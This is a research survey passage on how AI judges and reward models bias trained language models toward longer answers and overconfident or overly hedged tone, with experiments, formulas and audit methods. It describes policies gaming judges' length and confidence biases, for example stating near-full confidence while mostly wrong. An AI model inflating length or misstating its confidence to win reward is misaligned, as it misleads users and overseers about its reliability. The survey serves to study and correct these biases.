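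An outsider who suspects a particular judge and has access to it can use matched pairs made from the closed model's own answers to test whether the judge prefers that model's style. If it does, the result is equally consistent with several explanations. The model may have learned from the judge's verdicts or from answers the judge wrote, or both models may have learned from similar text or similar human votes.

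A classifier can narrow the possibilities, but only among candidates the outsider has thought of. The 82.4% figure comes from students whose teachers the researchers knew. The same classifier would still have assigned a model trained by a different teacher to one of the three known teachers. Asking the suspected judge does not help either. When Li and colleagues asked judges to recognise their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing.

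Public rankings provide more weak evidence. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, with a ranking based on human votes. Three Vicuna models, which they count as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. The gap could have many causes, since there are so few models and the two sites use different prompts.

An outsider can go further by training separate copies of an open model with the suspected judge, a second judge or random rewards. Comparing the copies would show whether the suspected judge can produce the style. If it can, the suspicion becomes more plausible, but the experiment couldn't show that the judge produced the style in the closed model, whose starting policy, prompts and strength of optimization are unknown. Outsiders could show that only if the developer disclosed which model judged the answers and who wrote the examples,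 and released a checkpoint from before the judging began. Olmo 3 is open enough for such an investigation, but most developers, as Li and colleagues note, don't disclose their training data.

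## Length

Researchers have measured length in trained policies more often than any other stylistic feature, partly because counting tokens takes no judgement. Answers usually get longer when a developer trains on a judge's verdicts. The judge may be the cause, but a policy can also learn to write longer answers directly from human labels, and some training algorithms can lengthen answers through a flaw in their objective. Unlike most stylistic features, length has been studied in experiments that change one of these causes and keep the others roughly fixed.

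### Reward models trained on three kinds of label

The classic experiments are in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The paper used 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are now very old, and trained each policy with PPO. The AI judge in every run was a reward model, but the source of its training labels varied by dataset. For WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. For Stack, Stack Exchange users upvoted technical answers. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in a conversation, and the label depended only on whether the prompt had asked for a helpful or an unhelpful answer.

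| Dataset | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Rise in reward | Rise at equal length | Share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |

The last two columns come from a length-stratified analysis, which asks how much of the reward the policy would have gained without changing its length. The researchers sorted the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bucket. The non-length reward gain is

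$$\text{NRG} = \sum_k w_k\,\big(\bar r^{\,\text{after}}_k - \bar r^{\,\text{before}}_k\big),$$

where $w_k$ is bucket $k$'s share of all the answers, old and new together.

Suppose we sort 100 answers from before training and 100 from after into two buckets, short and long. Before training, 80 answers are short and score 0, and 20 are long and score 1. After training, 20 are short and score 0.1, and 80 are long and score 1.1. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Within each bucket it rises by only 0.1, so the non-length gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 86% came from the shift from short answers to long ones.

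On WebGPT, few answers from before and after PPO were similar in length, so the method had little to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the run with three times the KL weight. Answers grew only to 120 tokens, but the share at equal length was still just 15.1%. The Stack figures have a different problem. The limit on answers was 256 tokens, so nearly all of them must have reached it, and the policy could not have gained much more from length.

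A low share doesn't prove a bias, because this method also counts any reward for the extra content in longer answers as a gain from length.

### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content entirely:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|.$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $L$ is the target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of that length scored 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5.

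A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models such as GPT-4, then compared each policy's answers with the model's answers before that training. On WebGPT, the annotators preferred the answers of the policy trained on length alone 56% of the time, and those of the policy trained on the real reward model 58% of the time. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

The researchers accept that the simulated annotators may like long answers too, but length can't fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained on length alone had a win rate of 56% with only 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing fuller descriptions. Without the penalty, answers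 grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

The policy trained with the reward model wrote 230 tokens per answer, nearly twice as many as the length-only policy, but its win rate was only two points higher.

### Why the researchers blamed the reward model

To find out why answers grew longer, Singhal and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time. They began with PPO, where they raised the KL weight, rescaled the scores, subtracted points for length or left the longest answers out of the updates. Some of these runs failed to learn. On WebGPT, the successful runs ended at 120 to 128 tokens per answer, compared with 230 for ordinary PPO. But in every successful run on every dataset, answers were still longer than before training, and the reward was lower than with ordinary PPO.

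The labels used to train the reward models modestly favoured length, with the longer answer preferred in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models' scores followed length much more closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The researchers think a small set of easy pairs is responsible. The reward models had low confidence on most of their training pairs, and when they were confidently wrong, they had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

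The most informative run used balanced Stack data. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length gap, then trained a new reward model on the rest. PPO with the original reward model had lengthened answers from 203 tokens to 257. PPO with the new one shortened them to 148, and the simulated annotators preferred the result 57% of the time. This effectively swapped the judge, so the 109-token difference is good evidence that the reward model drove the growth on Stack. Balancing wasn't the only change, however, since the new reward model also had less training data and was less accurate (61.9% against 70%).

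Balancing worked less well elsewhere. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and answers still grew to 82 tokens. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing.

A reward model for harmlessness was trained on Anthropic's preference data. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO with it did not lengthen answers. By contrast, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a strong positive correlation in a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Raters looking for helpful answers probably reward length more than raters looking for harmless ones.

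### When the model judges its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own answers instead of using a separate judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of judging, selected because their rankings agreed with people's. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. They trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and the improved model wrote and judged the next batch.

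The average length of answers to AlpacaEval's prompts rose from 1,092 after fine-tuning to 1,552 after one round of DPO and 2,552 after two (the paper gives no unit), an increase of 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. Repeating the training may alone explain part of the acceleration, because each round starts from the previous round's policy. The second round also used more preference pairs (6,942, up from 3,964) and a judge that had changed since the first.

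The model's verdicts decided every pair, so they are the likely cause of the added length, but that would not by itself show that they were biased. The scoring instructions gave a point for answering "comprehensively" and another for avoiding extraneous information. A judge that followed them faithfully would favour some extra length. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models to a fine-tuned baseline by growing margins. They acknowledge that length may have influenced the results and that the link between length and apparent quality needs more study.

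The successor, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), attributes this growth to the judge's length bias and controls it when choosing the pairs. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the best and worst scores for a prompt, answers that score at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the chosen answer. The same rule applied to the bottom of the range picks the longest of the bad answers as the rejected one. Take scores between 2.6 and 4.6 and ρ = 0.1. The shortest answer scoring 4.4 or more is chosen, and the longest one scoring 2.8 or less is rejected.

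This rule puts short answers among the winners and long ones among the losers. With it, the average answer length of a model based on Llama 3 8B went from 1,943 to 2,003 over four rounds, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. The rule controls length but doesn't show what was pushing it up, because it would hold length down whatever the cause.

Without length control, repeated rounds of training can make answers much longer still. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used the reward model Starling-RM-34B as the judge. After three rounds of ordinary DPO, answers reached a length of about 5,600, nearly three times that of GPT-4's answers. Adding a length penalty to DPO prevented any significant growth.

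### How DPO treats length

DPO's loss depends on the log-probability of each whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If an update raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 200-token answer gains 2 and a 100-token answer gains 1. When the chosen answer is the longer one, small increases spread over its many tokens can therefore raise its log-probability much more than the rejected answer's, which lowers the loss.

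DPO can magnify a tilt towards longer answers, but the tilt must already be in the training pairs. If a coin toss decided which answer in each pair was chosen, the pushes towards long and short answers would cancel on average at the start of training. The tilt may come from a judge or, as in the Olmo 3 pairs that no judge had compared, from a large model writing longer answers than a small one.

The preference for length can also come directly from people. When Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on their three datasets, without a reward model, the average answer grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The 64% increase on WebGPT came from human labels that favoured the longer answer only 55.7% of the time.

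DPO can change the length of a model's answers even without a tilt. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so both can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, whose length the loss does not constrain.

### How GRPO divides by length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more specific flaw in how GRPO spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens. For example, a model might write eight answers to a mathematics problem, four right and four wrong. A program, not an AI judge, gives each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. Two of the wrong answers are 100 and 400 tokens long and happen to share their first 99 tokens.

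1. The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.
2. GRPO divides the advantage by the number of tokens. Every token in the short wrong answer gets −0.01, and every token in the long one gets −0.0025.
3. At the 100th token, one answer stops and the other goes on. The decision to stop gets −0.01 and the decision to go on gets −0.0025.
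4. Both decisions led to a wrong answer, but the update discourages stopping four times as strongly. The policy becomes more likely to go on the next time it is in a similar position.

For right answers the effect reverses. Stopping gets +0.01 and going on gets +0.0025, so the policy learns to finish sooner. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that training only on wrong answers should therefore lengthen the output, and training only on right ones should shorten it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that, with a simpler training method, a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained on right answers alone.

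Researchers disagree about how much this matters in an ordinary run. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the two effects largely offset each other. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the bias "not very significant" in GRPO for this reason, but finds it more pronounced in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the effect with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, omits the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. With it, length still rose along with the reward but then levelled off, and wrong answers in particular were much shorter. Some of the growth under GRPO was therefore a product of the algorithm, while some came with better results and may have been useful. Because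 Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

When an AI judge replaces the program, answers are above or below average instead of right or wrong, but the arithmetic is the same. PPO may have the same problem. Its formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the code did in all five open-source packages they examined. They believe the division predates GRPO and may be left over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text has the same length.

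Singhal and colleagues used TRL, one of the five packages, in 2023, so their PPO runs probably had the flaw as well. Yet answers got shorter with the balanced reward model on Stack and did not grow with the harmlessness reward model, so the division can't have been enough to lengthen answers by itself. The evidence that the reward model contributed to longer answers in those experiments therefore still holds.

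A control run on random rewards is useful for other features but shows almost none of this effect. When the scores are random, an answer that begins badly is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the pushes on stopping and on continuing both average out to zero, with or without the division. To measure the effect, a developer has to keep the real judge and remove the division.

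### A doubling on Qwen3-8B

Large increases in length still happen with recent models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chat prompts for 400 steps of GRPO. The judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model whose training data people and AI curated together. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

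The researchers then repeated the run with what they call group relative reward rescaling, which replaces each score $R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group. Answers now averaged 1,178 tokens. The Arena-Hard score, which started at 77.2, rose to 90.6 with ordinary GRPO and to 92.8 with rescaling. At least by this benchmark's measure, the additional 1,165 tokens bought nothing.

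Ordinary GRPO can even do harm, as it did with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. It raised the model's average response length from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens. The model's Arena-Hard score, which isn't corrected for length, rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but its win rate on AlpacaEval, which is corrected for length, fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. With rescaling, the AlpacaEval win rate rose to 44.1% instead.

Li, Lou and colleagues attribute the growth to the reward model's bias towards length, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. They never swapped the reward model or gave it pairs of answers that differed only in length, and rescaling lowers the score of longer answers whatever the reason for their length. The penalty was also very small. With the α of 0.00133 they used for chat, an answer of twice the average length lost only about an extra 0.13% of its score compared with an average one.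 This difference probably mattered because many groups had nearly equal scores, and GRPO magnifies small gaps when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The effect of such a small penalty suggests that the pull towards length was easy to counter.

It isn't clear whether the division by length contributed. The paper's formula for GRPO omits it, but the researchers trained with veRL, one of the five packages in which Liu, Chen and colleagues had found it.

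The same paper contains a rough comparison in which a program, rather than a judge, scored mathematics answers. Ordinary GRPO changed the average length of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by between −16% and +25%, depending on the test. The base model and the tasks were different, and this model already wrote thousands of tokens per answer, so the comparison adds only slightly to the evidence that the reward model made answers longer.

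### Apportioning a rise in length

A practitioner who finds that a model's answers have grown longer can look for the cause before paying for another training run. For DPO, they can measure the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers, separately for the pairs that the judge compared and the pairs that it didn't. If the chosen answers are longer on average only in the judged pairs, the judge is the most likely cause, though it may have preferred the longer answers for their content.

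Practitioners using GRPO or PPO should read the loss function in the code, since it may differ from the published formula. If the code divides by length, it helps to plot the lengths of high-scoring and low-scoring answers separately over training, because the division should lengthen mainly the low-scoring ones. It also helps to record how many answers reach the maximum length, since the average can level off simply because answers are hitting that limit.

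A firm answer requires a few more runs, and the first step is to correct the judge's scores for length, much as one would for bullets. If padding answers from 200 to 400 tokens raises the score by 0.3 on average in matched pairs, the practitioner can subtract 0.15 points for every 100 tokens. The practitioner has to measure this slope on the judge in use, because judges differ widely in how much they reward verbosity, and on pairs about as long as the answers the policy ends up writing. An ordinary length penalty isn't a substitute, because its size isn't based on the judge's preference, and it has side effects of its own.

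In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a policy with GRPO and then repeats the run three times, once with the corrected judge, once without the division by length, and once with both changes.

| Run | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| Before training | 300 |
| Original judge, with division | 540 |
| Original judge, without division | 500 |
| Corrected judge, with division | 380 |
| Corrected judge, without division | 350 |

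The original run lengthened answers by 240 tokens. Correcting the judge reduces that increase by 160 tokens, so about two thirds of it was inherited from the judge. Removing only the division reduces it by 40 tokens. With both changes, answers still grow by 50 tokens, perhaps because the corrected judge still rewards fuller content.

The three figures add up to 250 tokens instead of 240 because the causes interact. The division adds 40 tokens under the original judge but only 30 under the corrected one, so the practitioner can report the judge's part as 150 to 160 tokens. A developer who can do only one extra run should use the corrected judge and leave everything else unchanged, because that run measures the judge's part directly.

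## Confident tone and hedging

A model trained on a judge's verdicts may sound more confident than its knowledge warrants, or become so cautious that its answers are hard to use. Tone is harder to audit than length because the right tone depends on whether the answer is correct. A confident tone suits a correct answer but makes a wrong one more misleading.

### Wording, stated confidence and calibration

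Assertive wording is a matter of phrasing. Linguists call expressions such as "I'm certain" strengtheners, and expressions such as "I'm not sure, but" weakeners or hedges. Stated confidence is a number that the model gives on request, such as 9 out of 10. Calibration is how well those numbers match the model's accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it states a confidence of 90%. (This has nothing to do with the miscalibration rate that compares a judge with people.)

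Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and computing the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\big|,$$

where group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, with accuracy $\text{acc}_k$ and average stated confidence $\text{conf}_k$. Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence in ten answers and gets six right, then states 60% in the other ten and also gets six right. The gap is 30 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 15 points. A model that stated 60% every time would have an ECE of zero, but its numbers wouldn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

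Assertive wording is hard to measure by counting words. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a reward designed to favour certainty, which counts words from a list that includes "certainly", "right" and "sure". It would count two signs of certainty in "I'm not sure that's right", even though the sentence expresses doubt.

A word count also doesn't capture how confident a plain statement sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked them to either rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on hedged openings about 10% of the time, but they relied on both openings with strengtheners and plain ones such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time. A policy can therefore seem more confident just by dropping its hedges.

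### Why a judge may treat assurance as competence

A judge that can't check an answer has to rely on other cues, and tone is a reasonable one. In multiple-choice answers from nine models from 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and those that expressed uncertainty 32%. But a policy trained on verdicts that use this cue can drop "perhaps" without learning any new facts, and the more often it does so, the less useful its tone is for judging its accuracy.

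To test whether a judge responds to tone or accuracy, an auditor needs four versions of an answer: correct and confident, correct and hedged, wrong and confident, and wrong and hedged. A judge that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones might reasonably score the confident version higher when the answer is correct and the hedged version higher when it is wrong. If it scores the confident version higher in both cases, it is rewarding tone.

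### How prompted judges treat hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) ran a test of this kind, called EMBER, on five prompted judges. GPT-4o added strengtheners or weakeners to existing answers, and people checked and corrected the results. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether that version was correct. Hedging doesn't change whether an answer matches the reference, so it shouldn't change the verdict.

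The figures below are the percentages of answers each judge accepted as correct. GPT-4 wrote the answers; 844 were right and 156 were wrong.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, strengthened | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, strengthened | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
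| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct answers that contained hedges, although it had the reference answer to compare them with. Llama 3 8B rejected more than half. Most of the judges accepted plainly worded answers most often and confidently worded ones slightly less often. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted hedged answers a little more often than plain ones, whether they were right or wrong.

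Some of the hedges may have led the judges to misread the answer. One began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could mistake for a refusal.

Wording made almost no difference to human judges' accuracy. Nine annotators judged a sample of 100 answers, three for each wording, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for strengthened ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. By that standard, GPT-4o's penalty is a bias on this task. But the annotators also had the reference answer and were asked to judge correctness. A user who doesn't know the answer may well prefer a confident one.

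In a second test, the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer without the reference. GPT-4o chose the correct one 93.3% of the time when neither answer was hedged, and 88.3% when only the correct one was. For Llama 3 8B, the same change lowered the figure from 77.0% to 46.8%. Hedging both answers made little difference to either judge's accuracy.

Preference training often compares two acceptable answers, and tone can then matter much more. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers reduced its win rate to 22.8%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this drop corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6 points. If the judge applied that penalty uniformly, training at β = 0.5 would divide the odds of a hedge by about 23. A policy that hedged in 20% of its answers would then hedge in about 1%.

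These five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger Llama was much steadier than the smaller one, so current judges may do better.

### Reward models and the people who labelled their data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They gave it a question asking for the capital of a country and a response that was just an opening, such as "I think it's". The model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

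To see whether this dislike of hedges came from people, the researchers examined the four datasets used to train the reward model. They treated the labels as human, though the name of one dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, suggests that models helped create it. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72% and 2.95%. The raters slightly disliked hedges and showed no preference for strengtheners.

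The reward model appears to penalize hedging far more than the raters did. The raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means hedged texts won 45.5% of those comparisons and plain ones 54.5%, the corresponding score gap is about 0.18 points. The reward model's gap was 5.89 points, over thirty times as large. The comparison is rough because the reward model scored fragments that contained no answer, which are rare in ordinary preference data. But reward models' scores also followed length more closely than the labels did, so it is plausible that something similar happened with hedging.

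The policies of that period shifted toward more confident wording, as one would expect. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the fine-tuned version used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with human feedback used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models, but that comparison covers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, so it can't show which caused the change.

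### What training does to stated confidence

The clearest evidence about policies concerns numerical confidence ratings rather than wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) took matched pairs made from RewardBench, added instructions explaining a confidence scale, and appended a random rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). It tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a policy whose own probabilities can serve as scores.

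Both models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, whether the text was the better or worse answer in the original pair. When the better answer had a low number and the worse one had a high number, they chose the worse answer much more often than before.

The researchers then asked two pairs of published models for their confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The models' stated confidence varied widely before PPO or DPO and was mostly high afterwards.

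Leng and colleagues also trained their own policies, with more mixed results than their summary suggests. Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B in nine of twelve comparisons (six tests, each with and without step-by-step reasoning), though they write that PPO made calibration worse. Accuracy rose in most of the twelve, and a model whose stated confidence is nearly always high becomes better calibrated just by being right more often.

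The published figures allow a rough estimate of stated confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. If it is underconfident at some levels, the sum is an upper limit. The last two columns below contain these sums for Llama 3 8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. TruthfulQA is a test built around common misconceptions.

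| Training | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | ECE, CommonsenseQA | Estimated confidence, CommonsenseQA | Estimated confidence, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 20.8 | 93% | 87% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 94% | 89% |
| PPO with confidence questions | 77.5% | 22.2 | 99.7% | 99% |
| The same, with a repaired reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89% | 87% |
| PPO with corrected scores | 77.0% | 4.6 | 82% | 79% |

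Ordinary PPO raised stated confidence by only a point or two. Its training prompts didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model rarely, if ever, had one to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a policy trained on its own fresh answers learns only from the confidence values it produces. Stated confidence can therefore stay near its starting level even when the judge has a strong preference.

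In the third run, the reward model was unchanged, and a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. The policy's stated confidence rose to nearly 100%. On a set of school mathematics problems, it got only 10.5% right but, judging from the figures, stated full confidence almost every time.

The fourth run used the same prompts but a repaired reward model, so comparing it with the third run isolates the judge's effect. The difference was about 11 points on CommonsenseQA and 12 on TruthfulQA. This may overstate how much confidence the policy inherited, because the repaired reward model gives weak answers a higher reward when their stated confidence is low.

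The result also varies with the model. For Mistral 7B, adding confidence questions barely changed the estimate on CommonsenseQA (from 95.2% to 95.3%), though repairing the reward model still lowered it to 88%. The Mistral reward model was trained on Skywork's preference pairs, while the Llama experiment used an existing reward model. Neither part of the experiment compares human labels with AI labels.

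### Two repairs, and what they leave out

The first repair, called PPO-M, trains the reward model further on copies of the same answer with different numbers. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, each with a high number $h$ and a low number $l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big).$$

The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one.

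The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores during training. It removes the number from the answer, gets a score $\hat r$ for the rest, and computes

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of earlier scores and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 receives 1.9 if the policy stated 90% confidence, and 1.1 if it stated 10%. For an answer that scores 0.5, the result is 0.1 with high confidence and 0.9 with low confidence.

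PPO-M and PPO-C hardly changed the policies' scores on two general chat benchmarks, but neither method checks facts. PPO-C treats an above-average score as a sign of a correct answer, so if the reward model gives a fluent error an above-average score, the correction rewards confidence in that error. Its formula is also linear in the stated confidence $s$, so a policy maximising this reward would state 0% or 100%, never 70%.

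When a program can check the answer, the developer can use a reward that makes honest numbers optimal. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives a model that states confidence $p$ a reward of $2p-p^2$ if its answer is correct and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2 = 2qp-p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=q$. Before this training, most of the model's errors were confident ones. Afterwards, it stated much lower confidence when it was wrong.

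Overconfidence can also persist in training without an AI judge. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it penalizes confident errors no more than hedged ones.

### Rubrics that favour assurance or caution

A developer can unintentionally write a preference for confidence into the judge's instructions. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model use a set of rubrics to compare pairs of its own answers on tasks such as creative writing. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) says this system "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even on ambiguous questions. The report attributes this to rubrics that penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and that reward a single, direct answer when the user asks for a recommendation.

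The report describes this as a possible side effect but doesn't measure it. The printed rubrics call for "a single, well-defined answer" where the user expects a choice, but the two prescriptive rules the report lists forbid only opening compliments and explanations of why the response is good. The report mentions the ban on hedging only in its discussion of limitations, so readers can't tell how it was worded or how strictly the judge applied it.

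Other developers deliberately favour a confident tone. *Beacon* (2025), a study of sycophancy, includes a judge prompt written to counter overly cautious answers. The prompt tells the judge to penalise evasive language and calls a clear, justified and confident stance "always superior" to an overly cautious one. A judge that followed this literally would penalise caution even on questions where nobody knows the answer.

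A judge's scoring can just as easily favour hedging. Suppose a judge gives 7 points to any correct answer, 0 to a confident error and 4 to a hedged error. A policy with a chance $q$ of being right earns an average of $7q$ points if it sounds sure and $7q+4(1-q)$ if it hedges. Hedging scores higher even when $q$ is 99%, because it doesn't lower the score of a correct answer. If a hedged correct answer earns 6 points instead, hedging scores higher only when $q$ is below 80%. A judge that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones can't set such a threshold, because it can't make the score for a hedge depend on whether the answer is correct.

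StepFun's rule of giving zero to overconfident claims could teach a model to hedge too much if the judge lets unnecessary hedges pass, but I have seen no measurement of whether it did. Anthropic's safety training offers better evidence. Models trained on human labels gave canned refusals, and models trained too long on AI labels gave stock reassurance. Neither is the same as hedging a factual answer, but both suggest that a judge can make a model more cautious as well as less.

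Excessive hedging can also come from instructions. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, includes system prompts that ask the assistant to express uncertainty with words such as "I guess" and "perhaps". One of these prompts also tells the assistant to be confident about what it knows well.

To detect excessive hedging, the auditor can count hedges on questions that the policy almost always answers correctly. A rise on these questions is stronger evidence of excessive hedging than a rise across all questions, which might reflect better calibration.

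Both errors harm readers. In a longer version of their trivia game, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds with feedback. One group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners among the first 20 rounds, and another saw five right answers with weakeners. In these misleading rounds, participants were less accurate with the underconfident assistant (66%) than with the overconfident one (76%). Once the assistant's tone matched its accuracy, the group that had seen underconfidence recovered better, reaching 98% compared with 86% for the other group.

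### Raters or judges

For policies trained with reward models on human labels, the raters probably set the direction of the bias and the reward models probably added much of its strength. Shapira and colleagues, who studied agreement with users, argue that such a bias must come from the learned reward, and they trace it to the preferences of the people who labelled the data. The evidence on hedging fits this account, since the raters mildly disfavoured hedges and the reward model penalised them heavily. The account fits the strengtheners in the policies' answers less well, because neither the raters nor the reward model preferred strengthened wording to plain wording.

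EMBER is good evidence that prompted judges comparing an answer with a reference can add a bias that people don't have. It doesn't include human choices for open conversation, where a judge that penalises hedges may partly be reproducing what users prefer. Leng and colleagues' runs show that a reward model can raise a policy's stated confidence when training prompts include a request for a number, but they don't show that the same thing happens to ordinary wording.

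It isn't possible to calculate each source's share from these studies. A developer could get a better estimate by training two reward models on the same answers, one with human verdicts and the other with AI verdicts, and then training a policy with each. The difference in hedging between the two policies, measured separately on questions they get right and wrong, would show what the AI labels added. The developer should keep answer length similar in the two runs, because Lamparth and colleagues identify expressed confidence as one of the features most likely to be entangled with corrections for length.

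## Recurring words and phrases

A policy can also overuse a single word or phrase. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring even though the passage has little need of it. A word that recurs because the subject requires it, such as "kidney" in a report on kidney disease, is not a tic.

A judge can make a rare word frequent only if the policy already writes it occasionally. If a policy uses "goblin" in one answer out of 10,000, a judge's bonus that multiplied the odds by 100 would bring the word to about 1% of answers. The same bonus would do nothing for a word the policy never writes. The word must first come from another source, usually the pretraining text or a teacher's answers. This problem hardly arises with length or tone, since every policy already writes answers of some length before a judge scores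 them.

Researchers have studied five expressions enough to compare them. For most, the evidence covers only part of how the expression went from first appearing to becoming a habit.

| Expression | Source of the verdicts | Evidence that the verdicts favoured it | Evidence of where it first came from |
|---|---|---|---|
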